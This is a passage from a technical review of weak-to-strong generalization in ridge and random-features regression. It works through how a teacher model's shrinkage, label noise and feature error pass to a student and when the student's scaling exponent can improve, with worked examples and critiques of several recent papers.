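The ideal teacher also could not be trained in practice, because its coefficients are the true ones multiplied by known factors, and computing them requires the answer to the regression problem. The negative result still holds, since it needs only an upper limit on what teachers can do, but the factor of 0.62 is a limit that trained teachers may not reach.

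Ildiz and colleagues derive a separate formula for a teacher that also interpolates and learns from its own m true labels. The two models' shrinkages multiply, so if each recovers half of a direction's strength, the student ends up with a quarter of it. The best teacher does roughly the reverse for strong directions. Simulations with 100 features agree with the formula. The lower bound still applies because it holds for any coefficients the teacher learns.

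### When samples outnumber features

All of this depends on the student having more features than samples. With n > p, ordinary least squares has a unique solution, and the student no longer shrinks anything. It recovers the teacher's coefficients exactly, apart from noise, and its error becomes

teacher's error + σ² · p/(n − p).

The second part does not depend on the teacher, and the first is smallest when the teacher matches the truth, so no labels can do better than true ones. This fits the plots with 500 features, where the gain nearly disappears as n approaches 500.

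*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the more common arrangement in which the student is the smaller model. In linear regression, fitting a model projects the labels onto the span of its features. If the student's features are a subset of the teacher's, projecting onto the teacher's span and then onto the student's gives the same result as projecting directly onto the student's. The student therefore learns the same weights from the teacher's predictions as it would from the original labels.

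The teacher does speed up training in their analysis. Part of the noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from randomness in the labels. A teacher that predicts the average label removes this part, so the student approaches the common solution in fewer steps. The advantage grows with the label variance and disappears when the labels are deterministic. A researcher who stops training before it has converged could easily mistake this advantage for a better final model.

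### The comparison with a change of inputs

Ildiz and colleagues connect their result to covariate shift, in which a model is trained on inputs from one distribution and tested on inputs from another. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) study this problem for ridgeless regression when the two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors but different eigenvalues. They find that a shift can lower or raise the test error, depending on how the eigenvalues change and how far the features outnumber the samples. On image data, blurring the test images lowered the interpolating model's error, while adding noise to them raised it.

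A teacher that doubles a coefficient produces the same labels as the true coefficient would on inputs twice as large in that direction. From this, Ildiz and colleagues conclude that the two problems are equivalent, in that for any pair of such covariance matrices, some teacher gives its student the same error as the model trained on shifted inputs. They infer that changing the input distribution cannot improve the scaling law either.

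The argument shows that the two problems have the same labels, but the smallest weights that interpolate those labels differ, because the student is trained on the original inputs and the other model on the rescaled ones. For example, with more samples than features and no noise, the model trained on shifted inputs recovers the target exactly and has zero error under any test distribution, while the student recovers its teacher exactly and keeps the teacher's error. The scaling result for teachers does not rely on the claimed equivalence between the two problems, but its extension to shifted inputs does, so the extension needs a separate proof.

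### What the noise assumption hides

Ildiz and colleagues add fresh noise to both the teacher's labels and the true ones, so the noise term in the risk formula is the same for both. In the worked example, this adds σ² to each error. At 10,000 samples and σ² = 0.1, the errors are 0.142 with true labels and 0.126 with the best teacher, so the best teacher's gain falls from 38 per cent to 11 per cent. With more data, both errors level off at the same value, which is why the paper lets the noise variance shrink with n.

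In the usual weak-to-strong procedure, though, the teacher's predictions have no fresh noise, so it is less obvious whether the fair comparison is with noiseless or noisy true labels. If the true labels are noiseless, the theorem holds as before. If they are noisy, the student with the best teacher has an error of 0.026 at 10,000 samples and an exponent of 1/2, while its twin trained on the true labels has an error of 0.142 and an exponent of 0. A teacher can evidently change the exponent by removing label noise. However, the ideal teacher can do this only because it knows the target from the start, whereas a teacher fitted to noisy labels has some of that noise in its coefficients.

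### Other spectra and ridge penalties

The lower limit on the ratio becomes uninformative if Ω tends to 0 or 1, because min(Ω, 1−Ω) then tends to 0. Mallinar and colleagues' *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* uses the multiplier 1/(1−Ω) to identify ridgeless examples of both cases. Ω tends to 0 for eigenvalues of the form 1/(k·log^a k) with a > 1, whose sum is only just finite, and to 1 for eigenvalues that fall faster than any power of k, such as k^(−log k).

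A lower limit of zero does not by itself improve the exponent. In the two examples just given, Ω approaches its limit only logarithmically, so the best teacher can gain at most a factor of order log n, which does not change the exponent.

With steeper spectra, a teacher can change the exponent too. For a ridgeless fit, n(1−Ω) equals the sum of s_k·ζ_k, which counts the directions in the transition between fitted and ignored. Under a power law, these directions make up a fixed share, 1/α, of n. Mallinar and colleagues note that a Gaussian kernel on d-dimensional data has eigenvalues that decay roughly as exp(−k^(2/d)). With d = 4, the transition contains only about 2√n directions, so 1 − Ω is about 2/√n. Suppose the target's energies still fall as k^(−1.5). The energy beyond direction n is then about 2/√n, and interpolating true labels multiplies it by √n/2. By the formula, the student's error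 stays near 1 however much data it has. A teacher that drops the unresolved directions reduces the error to about 2/√n, which raises the exponent from 0 to 1/2.

This exception is extreme. At 10,000 samples, the smallest eigenvalue that the student resolves would be about 10^(−43), far below what ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. The scaling proposition of Ildiz and colleagues does not cover such spectra. Still, the exception shows that the fixed exponent is a property of power-law spectra rather than of interpolation itself.

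A ridge penalty on the student has a similar effect and is far more common. Ildiz and colleagues extend their risk formula to a ridge student in an appendix. The penalty enters only through the budget equation for μ, so the best coefficients and mask keep the same form, with the new value of μ. They do not extend the scaling proposition, which would fail under this formula. If the penalty limits the student to n^z directions with z below 1, Ω falls as n^(z−1), and the lower limit on the ratio falls with it.

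This is because a ridge student has many samples for each direction it resolves, so the unresolved part of its labels adds little error. A teacher can therefore exaggerate the weaker coefficients greatly before the scatter outweighs the benefit. Minimising the formula under this condition raises the exponent of the bias by min(r,1)·(1−z). In the worked example with λ fixed at 1, where z = 1/2, the exponent rises from 1/4 to 5/16. Under constant label noise, this is still below the 1/3 that the same student could reach on true labels with a better penalty, so the teacher only partly corrects for a bad choice of λ.

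If one also re-tunes the penalty for the ideal teacher, the exponent under constant noise becomes 4/11 (0.364), which is above the minimax exponent of 1/3. The ideal teacher can exceed this limit because its exaggerated coefficients make the target signal in the student's labels stronger, relative to the noise, than it would be in true labels. A teacher that has to learn the target from noisy labels cannot add this information.

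## How a teacher's error passes into a ridge student

A teacher trained on noisy labels passes some of its errors to its student. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (ICML 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the error carries over when both models use ridge regression. Each model has its own random features, penalty and training inputs. With unlimited width and unlimited teacher-labelled inputs, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

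### Two filters in a row

A student with unlimited inputs has access to the teacher's whole function, so only the penalty restricts it. For the penalty to keep any effect, λ_s has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs n_s, and the student's effective regularisation is then μ_s = λ_s/n_s. Let c be the teacher's coefficient in direction k, scaled so that c² is its energy. If the student's coefficient there is w, the cost is

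(c − w)² + μ_s · w² / k^(−α).

The first term is the misfit. The second is the penalty, which is heavier in weak directions because the same output takes larger weights there. The cheapest choice is

w = s_k · c, with s_k = k^(−α) / (k^(−α) + μ_s).

The factor s_k is the same whether c is right or wrong, so the student shrinks the teacher's signal and the teacher's noise alike.

The teacher has already shrunk the true coefficients in the same way. Its average coefficient is t_k times the true one, where t_k has the same form as s_k but uses the teacher's μ_t. The student's average coefficient is therefore s_k·t_k times the true one.

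The teacher's actual coefficients scatter around their average for two reasons. One is the label noise, with variance σ². The other is the part of the target that the teacher fails to fit, which acts much like extra noise in a finite training set. Its energy is M = Σ (1 − t_k)² e_k, where e_k is again the target's energy in direction k. Together they give direction k a scatter of (σ² + M)·t_k²/(n − D_t), where D_t is the sum of the squares t_k². The student multiplies this scatter by s_k², so

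student's error = Σ (1 − s_k t_k)² e_k + (σ² + M) · Σ s_k² t_k² / (n − D_t).

Setting every s_k to 1 gives the teacher's own error.

Take the worked example again, with α = 2 and r = 1/8. The teacher is ridgeless and has 10,000 true labels with a noise variance of 0.1, which puts its cut-off at direction 6,366. The formula gives these errors for the teacher and three possible students:

| Model | Cut-off direction | Missed signal | Label noise | Chance error from the teacher's inputs | Total |
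|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6,366 | 0.021 | 0.100 | 0.021 | 0.142 |
| Student, heavy penalty | 100 | 0.167 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.169 |
| Student, moderate penalty | 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.072 |
| Student, light penalty | 63,662 | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.140 |

The student with the moderate penalty has half the teacher's error. It misses more of the signal than the teacher does but removes about 85 per cent of the label noise. The heavy penalty removes nearly all the noise but also too much of the signal. With the light penalty, the student is almost identical to its teacher.

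The exponents follow from the product s_k·t_k, which is close to 1 only in directions below both cut-offs. If the teacher resolves n^(z_t) directions and the student n^(z_s), both filters keep the signal in about n^z directions, where z is the smaller of z_t and z_s. The bias and variance then have the same exponents as a single ridge model that resolves n^z directions, 2α·min(r,1)·z and 1 − z. The student's exponent can therefore differ from the teacher's only if z_s is smaller than z_t. Whether a smaller z_s improves the exponent depends on whether the teacher was fitting too many directions.

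### Limited inputs

A real student has a limited number of teacher-labelled inputs. Like the ridgeless students of the previous section, it turns some of what it cannot resolve in its labels into scatter. An error of energy 1 in the teacher's coefficient k then adds not s_k² to the student's error but

w_k = s_k² + Ω/(1−Ω) · (1 − s_k)²,

where Ω is the sum of the squares s_k² divided by n_s. At unlimited width, the student's error becomes

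Σ e_k · [ (1 − s_k t_k)² + Ω/(1−Ω) · (1 − s_k)² t_k² ] + (σ² + M) · Σ w_k t_k² / (n − D_t).

The bracketed expression is the one Ildiz and colleagues derived for a fixed teacher, with the teacher's coefficients set to t_k times the true ones. The rest of the formula arises because this teacher was trained on a sample.

The second part of w_k strongly affects students that interpolate. Suppose the ridgeless teacher from the table labels 1,000 inputs and the student fits them without a penalty. The student's cut-off is then about direction 637, a tenth of the teacher's. At that cut-off, only 10 per cent of the teacher's noise would reach the student if inputs were unlimited, but scatter from interpolation raises the share to 85 per cent with 1,000 inputs.

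A ridge penalty prevents most of this. The fraction of the unresolved noise that returns as scatter is about n^(z_s)/n_s, the number of directions the student fits divided by its number of inputs. In the first section's example, with n = 10,000, the teacher fitted 631 directions and the student fitted 10. With all constants set to 1, the noise that passes directly to the student is 0.001. The returned noise is 0.00006 if the student has 10,000 inputs, 0.0006 if it has 1,000 and 0.006 if it has 100. It is smaller than the direct noise as long as the student has more inputs than the teacher has fitted directions.

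### Limited width

With p features, the effective regularisation μ of either model solves

λ/μ = (n − S) · (1 − S/p),

where S is the sum of the shares that the model recovers. This is a rearrangement of the equation in Defilippis and colleagues. It keeps S below both the number of samples and the number of features, and letting p grow without limit gives back the budget equation S + λ/μ = n. Wu, Chen and colleagues solve it twice, once with the teacher's sample size, width and penalty and once with the student's.

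The student's error still consists of a weighted sum of the target's energies and a term for the teacher's label noise, weighted by how strongly the student responds to errors in each direction. The student has no separate variance term because it trains on the teacher's predictions without added noise. Finite width adds error to each model separately through its random draw of features.

The teacher's label noise is about equal in all the directions it fits, while its feature error grows as k^α up to its cut-off, so most of the feature error is in the last directions the teacher resolves. With α = 2, a student that keeps the first tenth of the teacher's directions directly inherits about a tenth of the label noise but only a thousandth of the feature error. This is how a wide student can improve on the bias of a narrow teacher for targets with r > 1/2.

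### The scaling law

To get exponents, Wu, Chen and colleagues write every quantity as a power of n, the number of true labels behind the teacher. The widths are p_t = n^(γ_t) and p_s = n^(γ_s), the penalties are λ_t = n^(−κ_t) and λ_s = n^(−κ_s), and the teacher labels n_s = n^ν inputs. As before, the tightest of the limits set by the penalty, the sample size and the width determines each cut-off:

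z_t = min( (1 + κ_t)/α, 1, γ_t ),

z_s = min( (ν + κ_s)/α, ν, γ_s ).

The proof splits every sum over directions at the two cut-offs. Within each of the three ranges, the terms are powers of k up to a constant factor, so they are easy to add up. Yalda Shabanzadeh found a mistake in an earlier version of the appendix that estimates these sums, and the exponents here come from the corrected version.

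The theorem has two cases. If z_t ≤ z_s, the student inherits all of the teacher's exponents: the two for bias and the variance exponent 1 − z_t. The student's own random features add one more bias term, with exponent

γ_s + (α − 1)·z_s + α·(2·min(r,1/2) − 1)·z_t.

This term never matters for r up to 1/2, but for easier targets, where r is larger, it can make the student worse than its teacher. For example, when α = 2 and r = 1, a well-tuned, wide teacher has z_t = 0.2 and an exponent of 0.8. A student with only n^0.25 features and z_s = 0.25 fits more directions than this teacher, but its exponent is 0.5.

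If z_t > z_s, seven terms compete, and the smallest exponent determines the student's scaling law. Three of them start from the exponent of the teacher's own feature error,

E = γ_t + (2α·min(r,1/2) − 1)·z_t.

The last column of the table below gives the exponents for the worked example (α = 2, r = 1/8), with z_t = 0.9, z_s = 0.6, and both widths and the student's sample size equal to n.

| Source of the student's error | Exponent | Example |
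|---|---|---|
| Signal that the student fails to fit | 2α·min(r,1)·z_s | 0.30 |
| The student's random features | γ_s + (2α·min(r,1/2) − 1)·z_s | 0.70 |
| The teacher's feature error, in directions the student fits | E + (α + 1)(z_t − z_s) | 1.45 |
| The teacher's feature error, acting as extra noise in its training labels | E + 1 − z_s | 0.95 |
| The teacher's feature error, in directions the student cannot fit | E + ν − z_s | 0.95 |
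| The teacher's label noise, in directions the student fits | 1 − z_s | 0.40 |
| The teacher's label noise, in directions the student cannot fit | 1 − z_t + ν − z_s | 0.50 |

The teacher has an exponent of 0.1 because it fits too much noise. The student has an exponent of 0.3, limited by the signal it misses. If the student had only n^0.65 inputs (about 400 at n = 10,000) and its penalty were adjusted to keep z_s at 0.6, the last exponent would fall to 0.15, and the student's error would decay only slightly faster than the teacher's.

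### The teacher must fit more directions

A student can have a better exponent than its teacher only if

z_t > z_s.

Otherwise the student's variance is of the same order as the teacher's, and its bias is of the same order or larger. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe the teacher in this condition as the "richer" model, even though it is also called weak. The condition compares fitted directions, not widths, so a student with many more features than its teacher can satisfy it if its penalty is large enough or it has few enough inputs.

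The condition also applies only to exponents. In the first table, the student with the light penalty has a cut-off ten times its teacher's and still does slightly better, 0.140 against 0.142. If the ratio of the two cut-offs stays fixed as n grows, z_t and z_s are equal, so any gain is in the constant.

The condition is not sufficient either. In the first section's example, a student with z_s = 0.1 instead of 0.25 would have an exponent of only 0.2, below its teacher's 0.3, because it would miss too much signal.

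A second requirement is that z_s be below ν, meaning that the student's inputs outnumber its fitted directions by a power of n. Otherwise, the last exponent in the table is no larger than the teacher's variance exponent. A wide, ridgeless student has z_s = ν, so it keeps the teacher's variance exponent, and its bias exponent can't exceed the teacher's either. By this theorem, interpolating students never improve on their teacher's exponent. In the previous section, even the best teacher could not give such students a better exponent than training on true labels does.

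The paper is not fully consistent on this point. According to its corollary on the necessary condition, z_t > z_s is enough to improve the variance exponent, and its discussion of the kernel limit lists gains for students with very small penalties. The scaling theorem rules out those gains, as does the more detailed corollary on variance, which requires z_s < ν. The looser statements may be left over from before the correction.

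### What the proof covers

The scaling law is a theorem about the formula for the student's error. A separate theorem links the formula to the error of an actual student, and this link is weaker than the corresponding one for a single model. The guarantee of Defilippis and colleagues for the teacher is relative. For the student, Wu, Chen and colleagues bound the gap between formula and error by a quantity of about

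m^(−1/2),

where m is the smallest of the two sample sizes and the two widths. This bound doesn't shrink with the student's error, so it is informative only for slow scaling laws.

If all four sizes are at least n, the permitted gap is n^(−1/2), ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 0.01 at n = 10,000. For α = 2 and r = 1/8, the best-tuned error at that size is about 0.06, so the guarantee is informative. It becomes more informative as n grows, because the error falls only as n^(−1/3). For α = 2 and r = 1/2, the best error is about 0.002, well below the permitted gap, and the gap grows relative to the error as n increases. Narrow models weaken the guarantee. At r = 1/8, a width of n^(2/3) is enough for the best exponent, but the permitted gap then falls only as n^(−1/3), no faster than the error.

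The bound also gets worse as the penalties shrink, so an exponent below 1/2 is not always enough. Wu, Chen and colleagues claim full coverage for α near 1 and r near 0, where even the best exponent is close to zero. This range includes the case in which the student attains the minimax exponent while the teacher's error does not fall at all, so the theorem proves that such students exist. For most values of α and r, however, the link between formula and error remains a conjecture. Wu, Chen and colleagues expect a relative guarantee to hold for a broad class of spectra and targets, but they have not proved it.

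The proof is difficult because it involves two random stages. It first treats the teacher's coefficients as fixed and finds the student's error, then replaces the expressions that contain those coefficients with deterministic ones. The first step splits the student's error into the teacher's error, the squared difference between student and teacher, and a cross term. When the student is much better than its teacher, these terms nearly cancel. If the teacher's error is 0.1 and the student's is 0.001, an inaccuracy of 1 per cent in the first term is as large as the student's error. The single-model proof also requires the target to satisfy a regularity condition, but the student's target is the teacher's noisy function, which might not satisfy it.

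Both guarantees depend on the concentration assumption mentioned earlier. Independent features with light tails satisfy it, but Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many non-linear feature maps do not. They expect that a longer proof would also cover inputs spread uniformly over a sphere or hypercube.

### Checks on synthetic data and MNIST

Wu, Chen and colleagues test the formula on two problems that do not satisfy the proof's assumptions. The first has Gaussian inputs, a target that is a smooth step function of a single projection of the input, and features that apply a tanh function to random projections. The second uses the MNIST handwritten digits and similar non-linear features. In both, teacher and student have the same width and number of training samples, and the teacher's penalty is half the student's. They vary the width for three penalties at a fixed sample size, and for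 three sample sizes at a fixed penalty. The average errors over 10 independent runs lie close to the predicted curves throughout.

This is good evidence that the formula holds for non-linear features and real images, but weaker evidence about exponents. The authors estimated the formula's spectrum and target coefficients from a large dataset, so the test does not depend on power laws. The two models are also very similar. With a spectrum exponent of 2, doubling the penalty lowers the cut-off by at most a factor of 1.4, so student and teacher would resolve nearly the same directions. The test therefore does not cover the case where the formula is hardest to trust, in which the student discards most of what the teacher fitted and the parts of the student's error nearly cancel.

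## Better exponents through lower variance

A teacher overfits when it resolves so many directions that label noise causes most of its error. Its scaling exponent is then 1 − z_t, the exponent of its variance. A student that resolves fewer directions filters out some of this noise. If the share it filters out approaches 100 per cent as n grows, the student's error falls at a faster rate than the teacher's.

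### The condition for a gain

Wu, Chen and colleagues work out exactly which students gain in this way. At unlimited width, noise dominates the teacher's error if

z_t > 1 / (1 + 2α·min(r,1)),

so the teacher resolves more directions than the best-tuned model would. A student with n^ν teacher-labelled inputs then has a better exponent than its teacher if and only if

(1 − z_t) / (2α·min(r,1)) < z_s < min(z_t, ν).

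The lower limit ensures that the signal the student misses shrinks faster than the teacher's noise. The upper limit z_t makes the student filter more strongly than the teacher, and the upper limit ν ensures that it has many inputs for each direction it fits. The lower limit is always below z_t for an overfitting teacher, so for any such teacher, some student can improve on it with enough inputs.

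Finite width adds a condition on the student:

γ_s + (2α·min(r,1/2) − 1)·z_s > 1 − z_t.

The student needs enough random features to keep the error they introduce below the teacher's noise. For r up to 1/2 this condition holds automatically, because a student has at least as many features as directions it resolves. For easier targets, with r above 1/2, the student may need more features than directions. With α = 2, r = 1 and z_t = 0.5, for example, a student with z_s = 0.2 needs more than n^0.3 features, where n is the number of true labels. At n = 1,000,000, that is more than 63 features to resolve about 16 directions.

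The teacher must also be wide enough to overfit. Its width must exceed n^(1/(1 + 2α·min(r,1/2))), and its feature error must be smaller than its noise. The feature error then adds no condition on the student, because any part the student inherits shrinks at least as fast as in the teacher.

### A teacher that interpolates noisy labels

The worked example has α = 2, r = 1/8, unlimited width, and as many teacher-labelled inputs as true labels. A teacher without a penalty has z_t = 1, so its exponent is 0 and its error settles at the noise floor. The condition above becomes 0 < z_s < 1, and every student that meets it has a positive exponent.

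The best choice is λ_s = n^(−1/3), which gives z_s = (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3. Three contributions then compete:

- the signal the student misses, with exponent (1/2)·(2/3) = 1/3;
- the teacher's noise in the directions the student fits, with exponent 1 − 2/3 = 1/3;
- the teacher's noise in the directions the student cannot fit, part of which returns as scatter, with exponent 1 − 1 + 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

The student's error therefore falls as n^(−1/3), the minimax exponent, while the teacher's error does not fall. The student uses the penalty n^(−1/3), which is also the best one for a model trained directly on n true labels and the one the teacher should have used.

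The student can achieve a better exponent than its teacher because the teacher's overfitting adds little error in the strong directions. With α = 2, an interpolating teacher estimates each strong coefficient with an error of about 2σ²/n, only twice that of a well-tuned model. The teacher's noise floor comes from the thousands of weak directions that it also fits. The student's penalty suppresses these directions, and the labels still contain the information about the strong ones.

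The repair is not perfect, because the student also has to learn from a limited number of inputs. For α = 2, the error formula from the previous section puts the noise in each direction the student resolves at about

σ² · (2/n + 1/n_s),

compared with σ²/n for a well-tuned model trained on the true labels. If n_s = n, the student's noise is three times as large, so it does about as well as a well-tuned model with a third of the true labels. The exponent is the same, but for large n the student's error is about 1.44 times as large.

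The table below uses the full formula with a million true labels and a noise variance of 0.1. The interpolating teacher has an error of 0.104.

| Inputs the teacher labels | Best student's error | Error of the best ridge model on as many true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 100,000 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.017 | 0.012 |

In the first two rows, a teacher's label is about as useful as a true one. The teacher's error is spread over so many weak directions that it acts like fresh label noise in the student's training, and for α = 2 it happens to have the same variance as the real noise. With n^ν inputs and ν below 1, the student's best exponent is ν/3, so its error falls as the inverse cube root of the number of inputs. Once the inputs outnumber the true labels, the teacher's errors in the strong directions limit the student's accuracy. Even with unlimited inputs,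 the student's error in this example is 0.014.

### A teacher with too small a penalty

A less extreme teacher has the penalty λ_t = n^(−0.6), which gives z_t = 0.8 and an exponent of 0.2. The student with λ_s = n^(−1/3) again reaches an exponent of 1/3. With all constants set to 1 and a million true labels, the teacher's error is about 0.063 and the student's is 0.01. The teacher would need 10^10 labels, ten thousand times as many, to match the student.

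The student's penalty does not have to be exact. The exponent improves for any z_s between 0.4 and 0.8, which corresponds to penalties between n^(−0.6) and n^0.2, or about 0.00025 to 16 at a million labels. Most of these students do not reach the minimax exponent, but all of them eventually do better than the teacher.

How soon they do so depends on the constants. If the noise variance is 1, the full formula gives errors of about 0.057 for the teacher and 0.025 for the student at a million labels, so the student's advantage is a factor of 2.2 instead of 6.3. If the noise variance is 0.1, the teacher's error is 0.0121 and the best-tuned ridge model's is 0.0118, so the teacher's penalty happens to be nearly optimal at that sample size. Noise becomes the larger part of this teacher's error only beyond about 5.6 million labels, and at 10^10 labels the student's error is still a little over half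 the teacher's.

### Why a ridgeless student gains nothing

The scaling law gives a very wide student without a penalty the same variance exponent as its teacher, 1 − z_t, even if the student resolves far fewer directions. For α = 2, the error formula also shows how much of the noise gets through. Let x be the student's cut-off divided by the teacher's. The ridgeless student then passes on a fraction

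1 − 2x/(1 + x)³

of the teacher's noise. The fraction is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 0.70. A ridgeless student thus removes at most 30 per cent of the noise, whatever the sample size. With a noise floor of 0.1 under the teacher, the student has a floor of at least 0.07. Giving the student far fewer inputs does not help: as x falls, the fraction climbs back towards 1.

An interpolating student passes on so much noise because the part of the noise it cannot resolve becomes variance in its predictions. The fraction that becomes variance is about n^(z_s)/n_s, which stays constant for a ridgeless student and goes to zero for a ridge student as the number of inputs per fitted direction grows.

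The negative result of Ildiz and colleagues has a similar cause, although they compare the student with an otherwise identical one trained on true labels. In both cases, when a ridgeless student is trained under a power-law spectrum, a fixed fraction of the part of its labels that it fails to learn becomes variance.

### Narrow students with many inputs

A small width can replace a penalty. If the student has unlimited teacher-labelled inputs and an ordinary penalty, its width alone sets the cut-off, so z_s = γ_s. In the worked example, a student with n^(2/3) features reaches the exponent 1/3, the same as a single model of that width trained on true labels. A penalty can matter in this limit only if it grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

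Limiting the number of features works where limiting the number of inputs fails, because a student with few features and many inputs cannot fit all its labels. Least squares instead finds the closest function in the span of those features, and the noise outside that span averages out.

For easier targets, limiting the student's width works less well than using a penalty. With α = 2 and r = 1, a narrow student without an effective penalty can reach an exponent of at most 2/3, at a width of n^(1/3), while a wide student with the right penalty reaches 4/5. The narrow student falls short because of the error from its random features. Making that error small enough requires at least n^0.6 features, but the student should resolve only n^0.2 directions, so something other than width has to set the cut-off.

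### Simulations with power-law features

Wu, Chen and colleagues test the exponents on Gaussian features with exact power-law spectra, truncated at 20,000 dimensions. They plot the error of a teacher and several students against the number of true labels, averaged over 25 independent runs. In one plot, noise dominates the teacher's error, which does not fall as labels are added, but a properly tuned student follows the minimax slope. In another, the teacher already has the optimal penalty, and none of its students achieves a better slope.

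The measured errors lie close to both the deterministic formula and the predicted slopes. This is a stricter test of the scaling law than the MNIST experiments, where the two penalties differed only by a factor of two. It also covers the case where the proof linking the formula to the error is weakest, when the student is much better than its teacher. Because the data were constructed to satisfy the model's assumptions, the agreement supports the mathematics but does not show how often real teachers overfit in this way.

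### Gains in the constant

Two papers find the same mechanism in settings where it changes only the constant. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study ridge regression on features of equal variance, with the number of features growing in proportion to both sample sizes. The errors then converge to fixed values instead of following a power law. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, no ridge student does better than the teacher. If the penalty is too small, the outcome depends on the student's inputs:

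- With more inputs than features, the student does better for every sufficiently small positive penalty.
- With fewer inputs than features, it needs a penalty within an intermediate range, and sometimes no penalty is enough.

For example, suppose a ridgeless teacher has twice as many true labels as features and its student has half as many inputs as features. The error formula implies that the student can outperform the teacher only if the noise variance exceeds about 0.74 times the target's energy. With less noise, losing signal from a lack of inputs raises the student's error more than filtering out noise lowers it.

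Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, obtain a gain without any penalty. Their teacher uses d_t feature directions and their student d_s, with an overlap of d_o, and both have more samples than directions. For Gaussian features the variances are

teacher: σ² · d_t / (n − d_t − 1),

student: σ² · [ d_o + (d_s/n_s)·(d_t − d_o) ] / (n − d_t − 1).

The student keeps the teacher's noise in the shared directions. It reduces the noise elsewhere by the factor d_s/n_s, the same ratio of fitted directions to inputs that governs a ridge student. If the dimensions are fixed, both variances fall as 1/n, so only the constant improves. If the dimensions grow as powers of n and the student's directions are a subset of the teacher's, the formula gives the two variance exponents of the ridge student, 1 − z_s and 1 − z_t + ν − z_s. Dong and colleagues' student needs no penalty because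 it has few directions and many inputs, like the narrow students above.

Their simulations use 200 directions for the teacher and 100 for the student. With 400 true labels, 1,000 teacher-labelled inputs and a noise variance of 0.01, the formulas give these variances:

| Model | Overlap of 10 directions | Overlap of 90 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Student on the teacher's labels | 0.0015 | 0.0051 |
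| Student's features trained on the 400 true labels | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

The measured errors follow the same pattern. The student beats its teacher at both overlaps, but it beats direct training only when the overlap is small, and even then direct training eventually wins as the number of true labels grows. When noise no longer dominates, the student can do worse than its teacher.

These simulations test the variance formula more than useful learning. When the target is drawn as Dong and colleagues describe, its total energy is only about 0.0003, so at these sample sizes always predicting zero would give a smaller error than any model in the table.

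### Is this more than a repair of bad tuning?

In the kernel limit, refitting the teacher to the original labels with a larger penalty could give the same exponent as training a student. Training a student therefore makes sense mainly when the teacher can no longer be refitted, for instance because its predictions are available but its training labels are not.

The usual way to choose the student's penalty is to hold out some data and pick the penalty that gives the best predictions on it. If the held-out labels also come from the teacher, this rewards copying the teacher's noise, so it favours almost no penalty and misses the improvement in the exponent. Choosing a penalty that does improve the exponent requires either a small set of true labels or some knowledge of α, r and the noise level. The choice is easier because a wide range of penalties improves it.

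Another fair objection is that the "weak" teacher may be the larger model. A student that relies on being narrow to reduce variance must have fewer features than its teacher, which reverses the setup Burns and colleagues had in mind. A student with a ridge penalty can have any width, but extra features stop improving its exponent once the error from its random features falls at least as fast as the rest of its error. The gains that require a larger student come from reducing the teacher's bias.

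Differences in features weaken both objections. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that stronger pretrained models need fewer directions for a given task, so a large model could satisfy z_s < z_t because its features suit the task better. When they fixed the student and varied the teacher in an experiment on estimating people's ages from photographs, the student's relative performance was closely related to the dimensions and overlap of the two models' features. Moniri and Hassani show that a student can beat even an optimally tuned ridge teacher if the student's penalty is lighter on the directions that matter for the target. Both results concern the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent. In the random-feature model of Wu, Chen and colleagues, teacher and student draw their features from the same distribution and use the same kind of penalty, so the student has no such advantage.

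## Better exponents through wider students

A teacher can have a poor exponent because it has too few features, and no choice of penalty corrects that. Much of its error then comes from the random draw of its features. A wider, more strongly regularised student can filter out this error. In the theory of Wu, Chen and colleagues, this is the only way a student can gain a better exponent by being larger than its teacher.

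### What a narrow teacher gets wrong

Each random feature mixes all the eigendirections in random proportions. To reproduce a target that lies only in the first direction, a teacher must combine its features so that their first-direction parts add up and the other parts cancel. With p weights, it can cancel the unwanted parts in at most about p directions. Least squares prioritizes the strong directions, where uncancelled parts would add most to the loss, so the remaining error is spread over many weak directions.

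Oliveira and Paquette give formulas for the case where the teacher has unlimited noiseless data. With α = 2 and 100 features, the teacher recovers 99.98 per cent of the first coefficient, and its error is 0.024 per cent of the target's energy. Less than a thousandth of that error is in the first direction, and 82 per cent is beyond the teacher's cut-off, which is at about direction 64.

Suppose a very wide ridge student has unlimited teacher-labelled inputs and a cut-off at x times the teacher's. For α = 2 it inherits a fraction

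(x / (1 + x))³

of the feature error, which is 0.8 per cent at x = 1/4. A lower cut-off also shrinks the signal more. The best compromise in this example is a cut-off near direction 25, which gives the student an error of 0.0000088, about 28 times smaller than the teacher's. The student has to be wide because its own random features would otherwise introduce the same kind of error again.

### When the exponent improves

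For targets with r above 1/2, the exponent of the teacher's feature error simplifies to

E = γ_t + (α − 1)·z_t.

Wu, Chen and colleagues consider teachers whose label noise is not the main problem. Such a teacher can have a student with a better exponent only if the feature error dominates its bias. As in the previous section, z_s must be below both z_t and ν. The errors in the student must also fall faster than n^(−E):

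- for the signal it misses, 2α·min(r,1)·z_s > E;
- for its own random features, γ_s + (α − 1)·z_s > E;
- for the teacher's label noise, 1 − z_s > E and 1 − z_t + ν − z_s > E.

Since z_s is below z_t, the second condition can hold only if γ_s is larger than γ_t, so the student must be wider than its teacher. Taken together, the conditions also limit the teacher's width to less than n^q, with

q = 1 − α / (1 + 2α·min(r,1)).

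This is the minimum width at which a single ridge model reaches the best exponent under constant noise. The gain is therefore possible only when the teacher is too narrow to reach that exponent itself.

For harder targets, with r up to 1/2, a wider student cannot improve the exponent in this way, because the teacher's feature error is never larger than the signal the teacher misses, and a student that resolves fewer directions misses even more. For the same reason, no student can correct for an overly large teacher penalty.

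### A teacher with n^0.3 features

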